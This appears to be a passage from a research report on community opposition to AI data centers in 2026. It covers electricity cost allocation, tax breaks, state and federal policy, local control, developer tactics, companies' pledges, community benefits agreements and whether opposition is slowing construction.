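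In the earlier example of a 300 MW campus, $400 million a year in new equipment raised everyone's fixed costs from 10 cents to 11.1 cents per kWh. If such a law makes the campus pay the whole $400 million, the campus's fixed costs are about 15 cents per kWh and everyone else's stay at 10. The law also needs to require a minimum payment even if the campus never opens. Otherwise the utility's other customers could have to pay for unused equipment.

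State laws cannot solve the whole problem, because a federal commission oversees interstate transmission charges. In the PJM region, all retail customers share more than 95% of the connection costs that the Union of Concerned Scientists counted for 2024. In August 2026 Representative Josh Riley of New York introduced the Fair Data Act, a federal bill that would make developers pay for the generation, transmission and distribution upgrades their projects need.

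Tax breaks for data centers are under pressure as their cost grows. Many states exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax, so they give up more revenue with every new project. NationofChange, citing the research group Good Jobs First, reports that Georgia estimates its loss at $2.5 billion in a single year, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion. Ruddock cites a later projection of nearly $3.3 billion for Texas.

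Some rollbacks of these subsidies have been partial. Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity in 2025, but the same law lengthened the exemption for their equipment. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico campaigned on ending the state's exemption, but only the state legislature can do that.

Repealing a tax exemption does not by itself stop a project. Repeal matters most where a developer has a comparable site in another state that still offers the exemption, which is also why legislators hesitate to act alone. If several large states repealed their exemptions together, developers would have less reason to move, and each state could keep more of the revenue.

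### Washington

Federal officials have mostly tried to help developers build faster. President Trump's July 2025 executive order directed agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centers and to make federal land available. The order does not change local zoning, so it most helps projects whose main obstacle is a federal review. Such projects account for a small minority of the disputes that the trackers record.

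TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that Trump also accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty over the money the projects would bring. But when he ordered his staff in December 2025 to draft a law overriding state AI regulations, he told them to leave out state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

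On electricity bills, the administration has relied on promises from companies. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to provide or pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. The pledge is voluntary, so households whose bills rise cannot enforce it, whereas a utility commission can require companies to pay the rates set for their rate class.

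Some members of Congress want to stop construction instead. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for a national pause, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Such a law is very unlikely for now because the president supports rapid construction. Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri have also raised concerns about electricity rates, so a bill like Riley's, which assigns costs without stopping construction, has a better chance of attracting votes from both parties.

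### Who should decide?

States can use preemption to take decisions about data centers away from local governments, as West Virginia did in 2025 with House Bill 2014. The law exempts state-certified data centers from local zoning, noise and lighting rules, so counties cannot refuse these projects even if they object.

Supporters of local control argue that the people who will live beside a project should decide whether it gets built. Residents hear the fans, share the water supply and lose the farmland, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. "People deserve a say in projects of this scope," Amanda Swartz of Harwood told Rogelberg. Jessica Baker of Conserve Ohio told Ruddock that the large majorities in Ohio were a message to the state. The power to refuse a project also gives a council bargaining power, even if it intends to approve the project.

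Supporters of state or federal authority answer that a town's refusal affects people who had no vote on it. A region may lose construction work and tax revenue because a few hundred neighbors opposed a project at a hearing. Miklian cites research showing that homeowners with time to attend hearings have disproportionate influence over land-use decisions. The developer may also move to a poorer town that is less able to resist. Those who see AI as a national security matter add that a town council should not be able to slow the country's AI development.

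The argument that hearings don't represent the public is somewhat weaker now. Ballot questions reach many people who never attend a meeting, and in November 2026 they produced large majorities for restrictions. The argument that local decisions affect outsiders is stronger, but it applies to approvals as well as refusals, because a data center in one county can raise electricity bills across a whole grid region. That is a good reason for states and federal regulators to control grid costs, whichever way a town votes.

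The case for overriding a town's refusal is weaker for a data center than for a power line. A power line between two cities has to cross the land between them, so one town can block the entire line. Developers can usually build a data center elsewhere, so a single refusal does the country little harm. The case would become much stronger if refusals were so common that developers ran out of workable sites with power.

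State moratoriums can also override local control, by blocking projects that towns want. Georgia's House Bill 1012 would have forbidden cities and counties to issue permits for new data centers until March 2027. Mills vetoed Maine's bill because she wanted to protect a single project in a place that needed an economic boost. People who defend local control only when a town rejects a project are defending the outcome rather than local control. The same is true of officials who praise local choice in Franklin County but would override it in Ohio.

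A state could also limit local refusals without abolishing them. Federal law does this for cell towers. A local government may reject a site, but it must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons backed by evidence, and it may not block service altogether. A similar rule for data centers would have changed little in Tucson, where the council decided promptly and the developer built outside the city. It could have helped Saline Township avoid a settlement if it had also explicitly allowed a rural township to refuse a large campus when suitable land exists nearby.

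## What do developers do when a community resists?

A developer that meets organized opposition can move, redesign the project, offer money, sue, turn to a friendlier government or wait. Delaying a large campus is so expensive that giving a town much of what it wants is often cheaper than fighting. Some rejected projects reappear elsewhere, but it is unclear how many. In 2026 the largest AI companies promised to pay for the power their data centers need. Those promises are most reliable where a contract or a regulator's order backs them.

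### What each choice costs

The 300 MW campus from earlier sections gives a rough idea of the costs. Assume that its developer has spent $100 million on land and engineering, pays 10% a year for financing, buys electricity at 6 cents per kWh, and could lease the finished campus for $150 per kilowatt a month.

| Choice | Main cost to the developer | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait out a six-month moratorium | $5 million in financing, and $270 million in rent comes six months late | Natelli in Apex, North Carolina |
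| Switch from water to air cooling | About $17.5 million a year in extra electricity | Project Blue near Tucson |
| Offer money or binding limits | From a few million dollars to more than $100 million | Frederick County, Maryland |
| Sue | Legal fees, and a long delay if the town doesn't settle | Saline Township, Michigan |
| Build under another government's approval | Loss of city water or other services | Project Blue again |
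| Move to another site | Much of the $100 million, plus a new wait for power | Tract in Buckeye, Arizona |

The cooling estimate relies on Google's report that water cooling can cut a data center's energy use by about 10% compared with air cooling. A campus that needs 300 MW with water cooling would need about 333 MW with air cooling. If the utility can't supply the extra 33 MW, the developer has to install fewer computers, which would probably cost more than the extra electricity.

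Developers can afford to be generous because of the rent. Each week of delay would postpone about $10 million of it. The $14 million in payments that Related Digital agreed to in Saline Township equals less than ten days' rent on this imaginary campus.

A developer may make large concessions, as one did in Frederick County. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it agreed to contribute more than $110 million to schools, parks, a fire engine and other projects. It accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels at the property line, although the zoning would have allowed 70, which sounds roughly three times as loud. It will also pay for a system that supplies treated wastewater for cooling. Once that system works, the developer's maximum allocation of drinking water will fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000.

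In return, the county froze its zoning rules for the project during construction. If a later council restricts the use of the site, the county is in breach of contract. This gives the developer some protection against the next election, which matters because opponents in the county had gathered enough signatures for a referendum on the data center zone, though Maryland's Supreme Court blocked the vote.

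Direct payments to residents can backfire. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, residents near a proposed data center rejected $10,000 checks, as eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026) reports. Anti-bribery laws also make it difficult for governments to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for an approval. Spotlight PA (2026) notes that governments can still sign binding agreements tied to a project's likely harms, such as its demands on water or emergency services.

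### Do refused projects move elsewhere?

Daniel Aldrich, a professor quoted in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, argues that developers facing organized resistance relocate rather than stop building. He considers this the usual pattern for controversial facilities. Lichtenberg similarly says that large technology companies see a blocked permit as "a routing problem."

The argument is plausible, because a data center can operate in many places and demand for computing remains after a council votes no. Tract's second project near Buckeye fits it well. But Aldrich's statement includes no data tracking refused projects to their next sites, and a few examples can't show how common the pattern is.

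Even a new application from the same company may not be a relocation. Large developers pursue several sites at once, so a company refused in one county in March might have applied in another in June anyway. Conversely, a project may appear cancelled when the demand behind it has moved, because a small developer may give up entirely while its intended tenant, a technology company, leases the same amount of computing from someone else.

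To trace a refused project, researchers would need to know:

- the parent company behind the applicant, and the intended tenant
- the project's size and its requests for power, including duplicate requests in other places
- every later application by the developer or the tenant, with its date, location and outcome
- what similar companies did over the same period when no council refused them

The comparison in the last item matters most, because it would show how many of the later projects would have gone ahead anyway. Shell companies and nondisclosure agreements hide much of the other data. Utilities often know who has asked for power and where, so state regulators are probably in the best position to collect the data.

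If a project moves, residents of the second town get the noise, the exhaust and the demand on local water, though both towns may share any rise in electricity bills. The new neighbors may have less power to set terms, for instance in a Texas county without zoning or a township that can't afford a lawsuit. A poor county may also want the project, because the same tax payment makes a bigger difference to a small budget. The clearest sign of unfairness would be weaker limits on noise or water, or a larger tax break, at the second site.

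Carbon Direct has mapped income, race and environmental burdens for the counties where opponents blocked or stalled 46 projects. With a matching map of where those projects' developers and tenants went next, researchers could test whether opposition pushes data centers toward people with less influence.

### What six AI companies promised in 2026

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on January 13, contains the broadest set of promises. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) followed a week later. In February, Anthropic made a pledge about electricity prices. Google published its terms in March in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, written by its head of data center energy (Corio, 2026), and Amazon and Meta (2026) published theirs the same month. In the table, "none" means these announcements contain no such commitment.

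| Company | Power | Water | Local taxes | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ask for electricity rates high enough to cover its costs, and pay for the grid improvements it needs | Replenish more than it withdraws, and improve water efficiency by 40% by 2030 | Won't ask towns to cut property tax rates | Ended NDAs with local governments |
| OpenAI | Pay its own way so that its sites don't raise prices | Prioritize closed-loop or low-water cooling | None | None |
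| Anthropic | Pay for all grid upgrades, and cover price increases that its demand causes | Use water-efficient cooling | None | None |
| Google | Pay for all its power and for new infrastructure its growth requires | Replenish more than it consumes by 2030, and use air cooling or recycled water where supplies are at high risk | None | Declined to end NDAs |
| Amazon | Pay its full costs, including new power plants and grid upgrades | Return more than it uses by 2030 | None | Declined to end NDAs |
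| Meta | Pay its full energy costs and for the grid infrastructure it needs | Restore more than it consumes in 2030, and pay its full water and sewer costs | None | Declined to end NDAs |

The power pledges are strongest on wires and substations, whose cost a utility can add to one customer's bill. Charging a company for its effect on market prices is harder. In the PJM region, a data center that pays for its own substation can still raise the capacity price that every household pays. Anthropic addresses this most directly, by promising to estimate the effect with outside experts and cover it wherever new power plants aren't yet running.

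That promise covers data centers that partners develop for Anthropic. For existing data centers where it leases space, Anthropic says only that it is exploring further ways to address the effect. Microsoft's plan covers data centers the company builds, owns and operates. A town negotiating with a developer whose tenant is secret can't tell whether any of these pledges would apply.

Microsoft's tax promise helps towns because it protects the money that pays for schools and local services, but it doesn't mention state sales tax exemptions.

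Microsoft went further than its rivals in reducing secrecy. Google, Amazon and Meta told lawmakers at an Ohio legislative hearing that they still needed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. But Microsoft's *Putting communities first* says the company will still try to keep trade secrets and security details out of public records. The document also describes buying land as the first stage of development, and doesn't promise that Microsoft will tell residents before then. Open government advocates in Wisconsin praised Microsoft's decision on NDAs, but Wisconsin Watch (2026) noted that local governments had signed the agreements too. A council can refuse to sign an NDA whatever the company's policy is.

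### Which promises are enforceable?

A company can change a pledge on its website whenever it likes, but the pledge becomes enforceable once its terms are in a utility contract, a regulator's order, a permit or an agreement with a local government. Amazon reports that its contracts with utilities include minimum charges and financial guarantees, which protect other customers if a data center uses less power than planned. Indiana regulators approved one agreement that Amazon forecasts will save a utility's customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

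Meta has made a similar deal in Louisiana, where it will fund seven gas plants and 240 miles of transmission lines, according to Engadget's *Meta will fund seven new natural gas plants*. In El Paso, Texas, Meta would pay the full cost of a temporary gas plant through a regulated rate, which would protect households from that cost. Argus Media reports that the filing leaves long-term costs to later proceedings, so it is uncertain whether households will be protected after the temporary arrangement ends.

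Meta (2026) told El Paso's council in June that many of its commitments there were in binding agreements. The same set of deals gives Meta an 80% rebate on city property tax. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the rebate and the county's incentive are together worth about $110 million for the first phase and up to $550 million for all phases. Meta can truthfully say it pays its full power and water costs, but it pays much less than the full city property tax.

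A developer's payments to a community can be much smaller than its tax break. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project and receive an estimated $529 million in tax rebates. In Festus, Missouri, $40 million in community payments depends on the developer receiving its tax abatement.

Some signed agreements are also weak. In Pima County, Arizona, where Project Blue is under construction, the agreement requires air cooling, which is clear and can be checked. But if the developer breaks the agreement, the county can't ask a court to order it to comply. Disputes about renewable energy go to nonbinding mediation. The payments listed are projections, and the developer may spend the money as it chooses.

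There is some evidence that companies are keeping their promises, but most of it comes from the companies themselves. Amazon (2026) reports that in 2025 it returned three gallons of water for every four its data centers used. In remarks published by the Lexington Institute (2026), an Amazon executive said the company spent $1.8 billion that year on grid equipment and water utility improvements. Google reports replenishing more than 7 billion gallons of water in 2025, and Meta reports investing over $550 million in water and wastewater systems.

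Water replenishment doesn't necessarily help the town where the data center stands. Repairing leaks in the town's pipes leaves residents more water right away, but restoring a wetland may help the river basin over many years and do little for the town's supply on the hottest day of summer. A limit on the site's daily water use is more useful to residents than a company-wide replenishment total.

### One community benefits agreement in detail

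A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises specific benefits and limits to a local government or community group, which usually agrees in return to support the project or at least not to oppose it. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one in late 2025 for three AI data center buildings on two campuses. When the Federation of American Scientists began searching for data center agreements, Lancaster's was the only one that was fully signed and publicly posted, according to the group's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. The group had to file public records requests to get some of the others.

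The main terms appear in City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*:

- **Water:** each campus may use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day. The previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000.
- **Noise:** neither campus may exceed the existing background noise at nearby homes and parks.
- **Money:** the owners pay $20 million in stages, half for economic development and half for clean energy and sustainability.
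- **Enforcement:** the city can ask a court to order compliance or even stop operations. If the owners miss a payment, it can draw on a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay.
- **Sale:** any new owner must take on the same obligations.

The city gives the developer no tax breaks. The water limit is the best term because anyone with a meter reading can tell whether the campus has exceeded it.

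The draft contract, City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), bases its noise limit on the quietest hour that engineers measure before construction, with separate levels for day and night near homes. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* objects that the contract sets no decibel limit, but the measurements will produce a number, probably a low one. The paper's more serious concern is that each campus could meet the limit separately while the two together exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the agreement allows noise complaints only once every two years.

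The promise of 100% clean electricity is much weaker than it sounds, because an owner can meet it by buying renewable energy credits from anywhere in the United States while the building runs on ordinary grid power. Under the draft, a ten-year contract satisfies the requirement for the agreement's whole 20-year term. An owner can also reduce the requirement to 80% with a single payment, which is $2.5 million for a building on the eastern campus.

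Suppose the building draws 100 MW all year. The missing 20% would come to about 1.75 million megawatt-hours over ten years, so the payment would be $1.43 per megawatt-hour, or about a seventh of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Paying the city is cheaper for the owner if clean energy costs more than that.

Residents had little part in the deal. A local group, Lancaster Stands Up, said it received the text only two days before the council voted, according to Columbia Law School. The committee that decides how to spend the economic development money has no direct community representative. Enforcement depends on the city's willingness to act, as World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* points out, and a future council may not want to sue a large taxpayer.

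Agreements elsewhere vary in what they cover. Of ten that the Federation of American Scientists compared, eight included financial contributions, but only six addressed water and five addressed noise. The federation wrote in its summary that none had binding employment terms, but by its own account the agreements in El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis all impose financial penalties if the developer creates too few jobs.

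### Lawsuits, lobbying and public relations

Developers had begun to challenge local resistance in court and had won some cases, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*, published in August 2026. Saline Township settled partly because it couldn't afford a long case. On the earlier assumptions, the developer of a 300 MW campus collects more than $1 million in rent a day, enough to cover a legal bill of that size. A town that has zoned a suitable site should be in a stronger position than Saline was. Developers also lose in court, as they did when defending the rezonings for the PW Digital Gateway.

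Lobbying can remove an obstacle across a whole state. In Maryland, limits on backup generators led a tenant to leave a 2,100-acre site that the developer Quantum Loophole was preparing. The developer's public relations firm argued that if hospitals could have generators, data centers should have them too. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026) reports that a law allowing the generators passed in 2024. Quantum Loophole later left the project because of legal disputes.

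Developers increasingly run local publicity campaigns that resemble election campaigns. Consultants told Bisnow that developers should start a year or more before a rezoning vote, study local media and recruit sympathetic residents to speak for the project. Some firms ghostwrite articles, organize town halls and track local opinion. These campaigns can inform residents, but they can also make paid advocacy look like spontaneous support. The industry spent heavily in the November 2026 elections but had little success.

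### Does early openness reduce refusals?

Carbon Direct concludes from seven cases that secrecy produces faster and more lasting opposition than any other concern, and that late offers of benefits "consistently fail." The cases help explain why residents got angry, but they can't show that openness works, because all 46 projects in the dataset were blocked or stalled. Projects rescued by a late offer aren't in the dataset, so any late offer in it will have failed. In Saline Township, the developer agreed to payments and limits after the refusal, and the campus is now under construction.

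Much of the support for early openness comes from firms that sell help with it, including Carbon Direct. Their advice may be right, but they benefit if developers believe it. The co-founder of Milldam Public Relations told Bisnow that the industry needs better outreach, and the firm started a service in April 2026 to help write community benefits agreements. *Community Benefits Agreements Can Build Trust in Data Center Projects* (Malito, Ronda and Forman, 2026), a column tagged with the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also recommends such agreements.

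David Tolson, chief executive of the developer DBT Data, told Bisnow that a community had rejected five earlier projects whose developers wouldn't name the end user or share other key details. DBT promised to show residents detailed plans before filing them, and Tolson says the company now has their support. This is only one case, and the account comes from the company that benefited.

Openness also has drawbacks for a developer. A Visa executive told an industry event that landowners raise their prices when they learn that the buyer wants to build a data center. A developer can avoid much of that problem by fixing the price privately in an option contract and then announcing the project before it negotiates with officials. Early notice also gives opponents more time to organize, which is harder to avoid. In Apex, residents had about seven months before Natelli withdrew.

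A fair test of whether openness helps developers win approval would compare approved and refused projects of similar size in similar places, and record when residents learned the developer's name, the tenant and the expected use of power and water. It would also have to account for developers being more open where they expect support. Without such a test, openness seems most likely to help where residents mainly want better terms or resent secrecy. It probably won't persuade people who don't want a data center nearby.

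## Does local opposition slow the building of AI data centers?

Local opposition has stopped many projects, but data center construction was still growing fast in late 2026. Projects close to opening run late mostly because of shortages of electricity, equipment and workers. Opposition usually stops a project well before it would have opened, so recent refusals have had little time to affect the construction figures. Developers also propose far more data centers than they can build, which has probably kept the effect of opposition on construction small so far.

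### How large are the canceled projects by comparison?

The 25 projects that Heatmap Pro counted as canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW. The table compares that with four larger quantities. The worldwide figures come from the research firm Sightline Climate (Axios and Sightline Climate, 2026). The growth figure uses a forecast in Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The 2035 figure is a forecast by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, cited by Gizmodo.

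| Quantity | Size | 4.7 GW as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers that opened worldwide in 2025 | nearly 6 GW | about 80% |
| Expected growth in US data center demand, 2025 to 2027 | 35 GW | 13% |
| Expected US data center demand in 2035 | 106 GW | 4% |
| Large data centers announced worldwide since 2024 | 190 GW | 2.5% |

The large share in the top row overstates the power of opposition because it compares canceled proposals with data centers that opened in 2025. Those data centers were what remained of a larger group of proposals, and some of the canceled projects would have failed even without opposition. The share would be even larger if the comparison included only American openings.

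The 106 GW forecast covers every data center expected to be running in 2035, including those open today, while the 4.7 GW covers only plans canceled in one year. Demand forecasts also normally allow for some proposals failing, so subtracting the canceled projects from the 106 GW would count those failures twice.

Counting projects avoids some of these problems. Of the 898 projects with dates in Miklian's inventory, developers had started building 388 (43%) by October 2026 and canceled 95 (11%), while 415 (46%) were still only announced. Among the 483 that had started or been canceled, about one in five was canceled. The inventory counts cancellations for any reason, so the share canceled because of opposition must be lower.

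Industrial Info Resources' figures give a similar result. Egan reported that in July 2026 the firm was tracking 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The firm listed 353 projects, worth $205 billion, as canceled or on hold for the same years, equal to about 11% of the number tracked and 7% of the value. The 353 projects also include those stopped for reasons other than local opposition.

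### Is construction still growing?

In October 2026, spending on data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion, 93.9% more than a year earlier. It was the 11th monthly increase in a row, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). Axios (2026) notes that this spending covers only the buildings, not the servers and chips inside them. By contrast, total American construction spending in September was 2.7% lower than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

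Developers were also starting new projects at a high rate. Construction Owners reported that the data firm ConstructConnect counted $77.7 billion of American data center construction starts in 2025, up 190% from the year before. Starts in 2026 had already reached $84.1 billion by early September, according to *Data Center Spending Surges* (Laezman, 2026).

In October 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring Despite Some Bumps* described delays and moratoriums as real but "not the whole story." The firm had listed more than $204 billion of starts for the third quarter (Levin, 2026, *U.S. Q3 Data Center Kickoffs Drive Billions in Project Spending*) and $160 billion for the fourth (Industrial Info Resources, *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs*). The lower number is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the firm published the first list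 as the quarter began and the second near the quarter's end. Both lists include planned starts, which can slip.

The largest technology companies have not cut back much either. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and early guidance pointed to more in 2027. These totals are worldwide, and much of the money buys equipment. Google, for example, spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking. Only Microsoft lowered its forecast, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

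This evidence shows that opposition has not ended the boom, but it doesn't show whether the boom would have been larger without opposition. Construction spending in October 2026 mostly reflects projects approved months or years earlier. A campus that a council refused in late 2025 might otherwise have broken ground in mid-2026, with most of the spending in 2027. Anirban Basu, chief economist of a construction trade association, told Peck that approved projects would sustain the growth for "the next few quarters." If refusals have reduced construction noticeably, the reduction is most likely to appear in the figures for 2027 and 2028.

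### How much of the capacity due in 2026 is late?

In March 2026, Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the large data center capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open by the end of the year. At least 16 GW was due, in about 140 projects, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Developers had only announced the other 11 GW, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was late.

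The estimate already assumed some fast building. If half of the 16 GW slipped, 8 GW would still open, 3 GW more than was under construction. The estimate was of delays, but some news outlets misreported it as a claim that half of the data centers had been canceled. Axios reported that the firm had only nine canceled projects in its database.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data center forecasts, published a rebuttal in June, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). It reported that in six months the firm's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for data centers that the largest technology companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and lease out.

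The rebuttal's first main criticism is that Sightline Climate's list misses many projects. Satellite images showed that two technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, not counting the buildings that other developers were putting up. The second is that most of the supposedly late capacity was never likely to open in 2026. For instance, a company called Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. SemiAnalysis generally expects such early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later.

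Later figures support the criticism that the list was incomplete. In April, CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cited an estimate that 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction. The estimate appeared in a passage on Bloomberg's interviews with Sightline Climate and other analysts. In August, Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* gave a different count, with about 37 GW due in 2027 and at least land clearing begun on roughly 17 GW of it. Four more months of construction and a looser definition of when construction starts explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

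The two firms disagree less than their headlines suggest. Sightline Climate compared progress with the dates that developers announced, while SemiAnalysis compared it with a forecast that already allowed for delays, so many developers can miss their targets without changing that forecast. Sightline Climate's estimate is therefore useful for judging developers' promises, while SemiAnalysis's approach is better for judging how much capacity will open. But a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate, and SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to disparage rival data.

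In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same range to a firm called Currence. It gives the same figures as Sightline Climate (777 projects, 190 GW announced and 16 GW due in 2026), so it should not count as a second estimate.

Data on completed projects had not settled the dispute by early December. Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW of new US data center capacity in the first quarter of 2026 and expected another 11.5 GW over the rest of the year, according to the American Public Power Association. To meet that forecast, developers would have to finish an average of 3.8 GW a quarter, about 75% more than in the first. Goldman Sachs also expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity due over the next one to two years to open on time, compared with 72% in the past. That estimate is close to Sightline Climate's range but covers a longer period.

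More delays are likely in 2027. Projects totaling about 20 GW of the 37 GW due that year had not begun clearing land by August 4, and the median project takes about 18 months from clearing to completion. The analytics firm SynMax therefore expects only a little over 20 GW to open. That would still exceed the 13.7 GW that Goldman Sachs forecast for 2026.

### What causes the delays?

Getting electricity is probably the most common obstacle. Connecting to the grid can take seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Business Report calls access to power the biggest obstacle and estimates that developers are still seeking it for roughly 600 GW of proposed American data centers. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that grid constraints are delaying projects in the United States and Europe, and that developers have responded by planning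 their own gas plants.

Equipment shortages can delay a building even after the utility is ready. Data centers need transformers and switchgear (equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits). An executive at the developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive that a finished building can't be powered up until both arrive. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that one small transformer part takes three to five years to obtain.

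Fortune (2026) reports that there are also too few electricians, power line workers and other tradespeople for the planned construction. The shortage is worse at remote sites, since workers have to move there. Companies building in Abilene, Texas, have paid inflated wages and provided housing on site.

Finance has so far been a bigger problem for small developers than for large ones. Manufacturers of on-site power systems commonly require a deposit of 10% to 15% of the price to hold a place in the queue, which favors companies with plenty of cash. But Fitzgerald calculates that even at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell by 70% to about $62 billion over the year to September 2026. If investors lose confidence in AI, construction could slow sharply even in towns that welcome it.

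Local opposition also slows the building of data centers. Olivia Wang, an analyst at Sightline Climate, told Latitude Media that it was "now a true material driver of attrition" among planned projects. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists it with labor and equipment shortages as a threat even to projects backed by large technology companies.

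These organizations rank the causes of delay but don't state what share of it each one accounts for. Neither Goldman Sachs nor an analyst at the property firm CBRE put local opposition first. Goldman Sachs found that supply chain and labor problems were the most common causes. Construction Owners reported that the CBRE analyst named power and electrical equipment as the main reason for construction delays.

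These rankings probably understate opposition, because they mostly cover projects that are under construction or due soon, and those have usually already won local approval. A campus that a county board rejected two years earlier would not be included. To judge fairly how much each cause matters, researchers would have to follow a group of proposals from their announcement and record every obstacle each one met.

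Even then, the causes of delay would be hard to separate. At Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, the developers planned to begin operating in late 2026 on power from two gas plants. Under their plan, each plant would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the regulators ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision by three months, citing both about 7,155 public comments and Oracle's plan to change its application.

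Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Environmental groups intervened in the federal review, and federal staff objected because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. By June, SemiAnalysis had moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029, while Oracle was still promising customers delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition slowed every step. But the project also had an awkward emissions plan and no existing gas supply, so it might have opened late even without protest.

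### How opposition could matter more than its share of projects

A refusal or a pause can delay a project far longer than it first appears to, depending on what else the project is waiting for. Suppose a campus needs four years to get a grid connection. A six-month moratorium adds no delay if the utility works on the connection meanwhile, but it adds six months if the utility waits for zoning approval. The moratorium also matters more if the developer avoids the grid by building its own gas plant in 18 months, because local approval may then become the slowest step. The gas plant also gives neighbors an air quality objection.

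Opposition also makes approved projects more expensive. Suppose a developer spends $20 million preparing each proposal. The average preparation cost per approved site is $25 million if councils approve 80% of proposals, and $40 million if they approve half. Lenders may also charge more for the added risk. An extra percentage point of interest on $3 billion borrowed for a 300 MW campus would cost $30 million a year.

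Some lost projects don't appear in any count, because an early restriction can lead developers to skip a county before they propose anything there. The remaining sites may be farther from power lines, gas and workers, so they can take longer to develop.

Developers could also build in other countries. AI models can be trained far from their users, so much of this work could move if American sites became too scarce. But foreign grids have limits too, as BloombergNEF's findings on Europe show. None of the refused projects described in earlier sections is known to have moved abroad.

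The risk has probably grown since the November 2026 elections. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. All American data centers needed about 31 GW in 2025, so developers would probably have abandoned much of the 191 GW whatever voters decided. The locations matter more than the total because early moratoriums often covered places with little planned construction, while these three states are among the industry's largest markets.

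### How it could matter less

Many canceled projects would never have been built, even without local opposition. By April 2026, companies had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 GW of large users, over 87% of it for data centers. That is nearly five times the highest demand the Texas grid has met. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of these requests phantom demand. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, expects developers to complete only about 10% of the projects now under way, according to Gizmodo.

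Latitude Media reports that developers also propose the same data center in several places to see which can supply power and permits fastest. Suppose a company applies for a 300 MW campus in four counties, and three refuse. A tracker could correctly record three canceled projects totaling 900 MW, even though the company would still build the campus it wanted in the fourth county. Large companies often hold spare land for this reason. There is little evidence on how often refused projects move, but Knuhtsen and colleagues also report that developers often withdraw before a vote and try somewhere friendlier.

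Spare sites protect a developer only while refusals are fairly uncommon. If each of four counties independently had a 20% chance of refusing, all four would refuse about once in 600 cases. At 60%, it would happen in 13% of cases, and at 80%, in 41%. Refusals are not independent, because opinion has turned against data centers across the country, so the chance of all four refusing is higher than these figures. Opposition could therefore have little effect on total construction for years and then suddenly have a large one.

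Many restrictions also apply outside the main markets or have come too late to affect current construction. Maine had less than 5 MW of data centers planned when its legislature passed a statewide moratorium, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Texas is a far larger market, but Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* reports that the state's pause on new approvals should have little effect on the nearly $90 billion of construction already under way there. The pause could have a much larger effect in 2028, when projects now awaiting approval might have opened.

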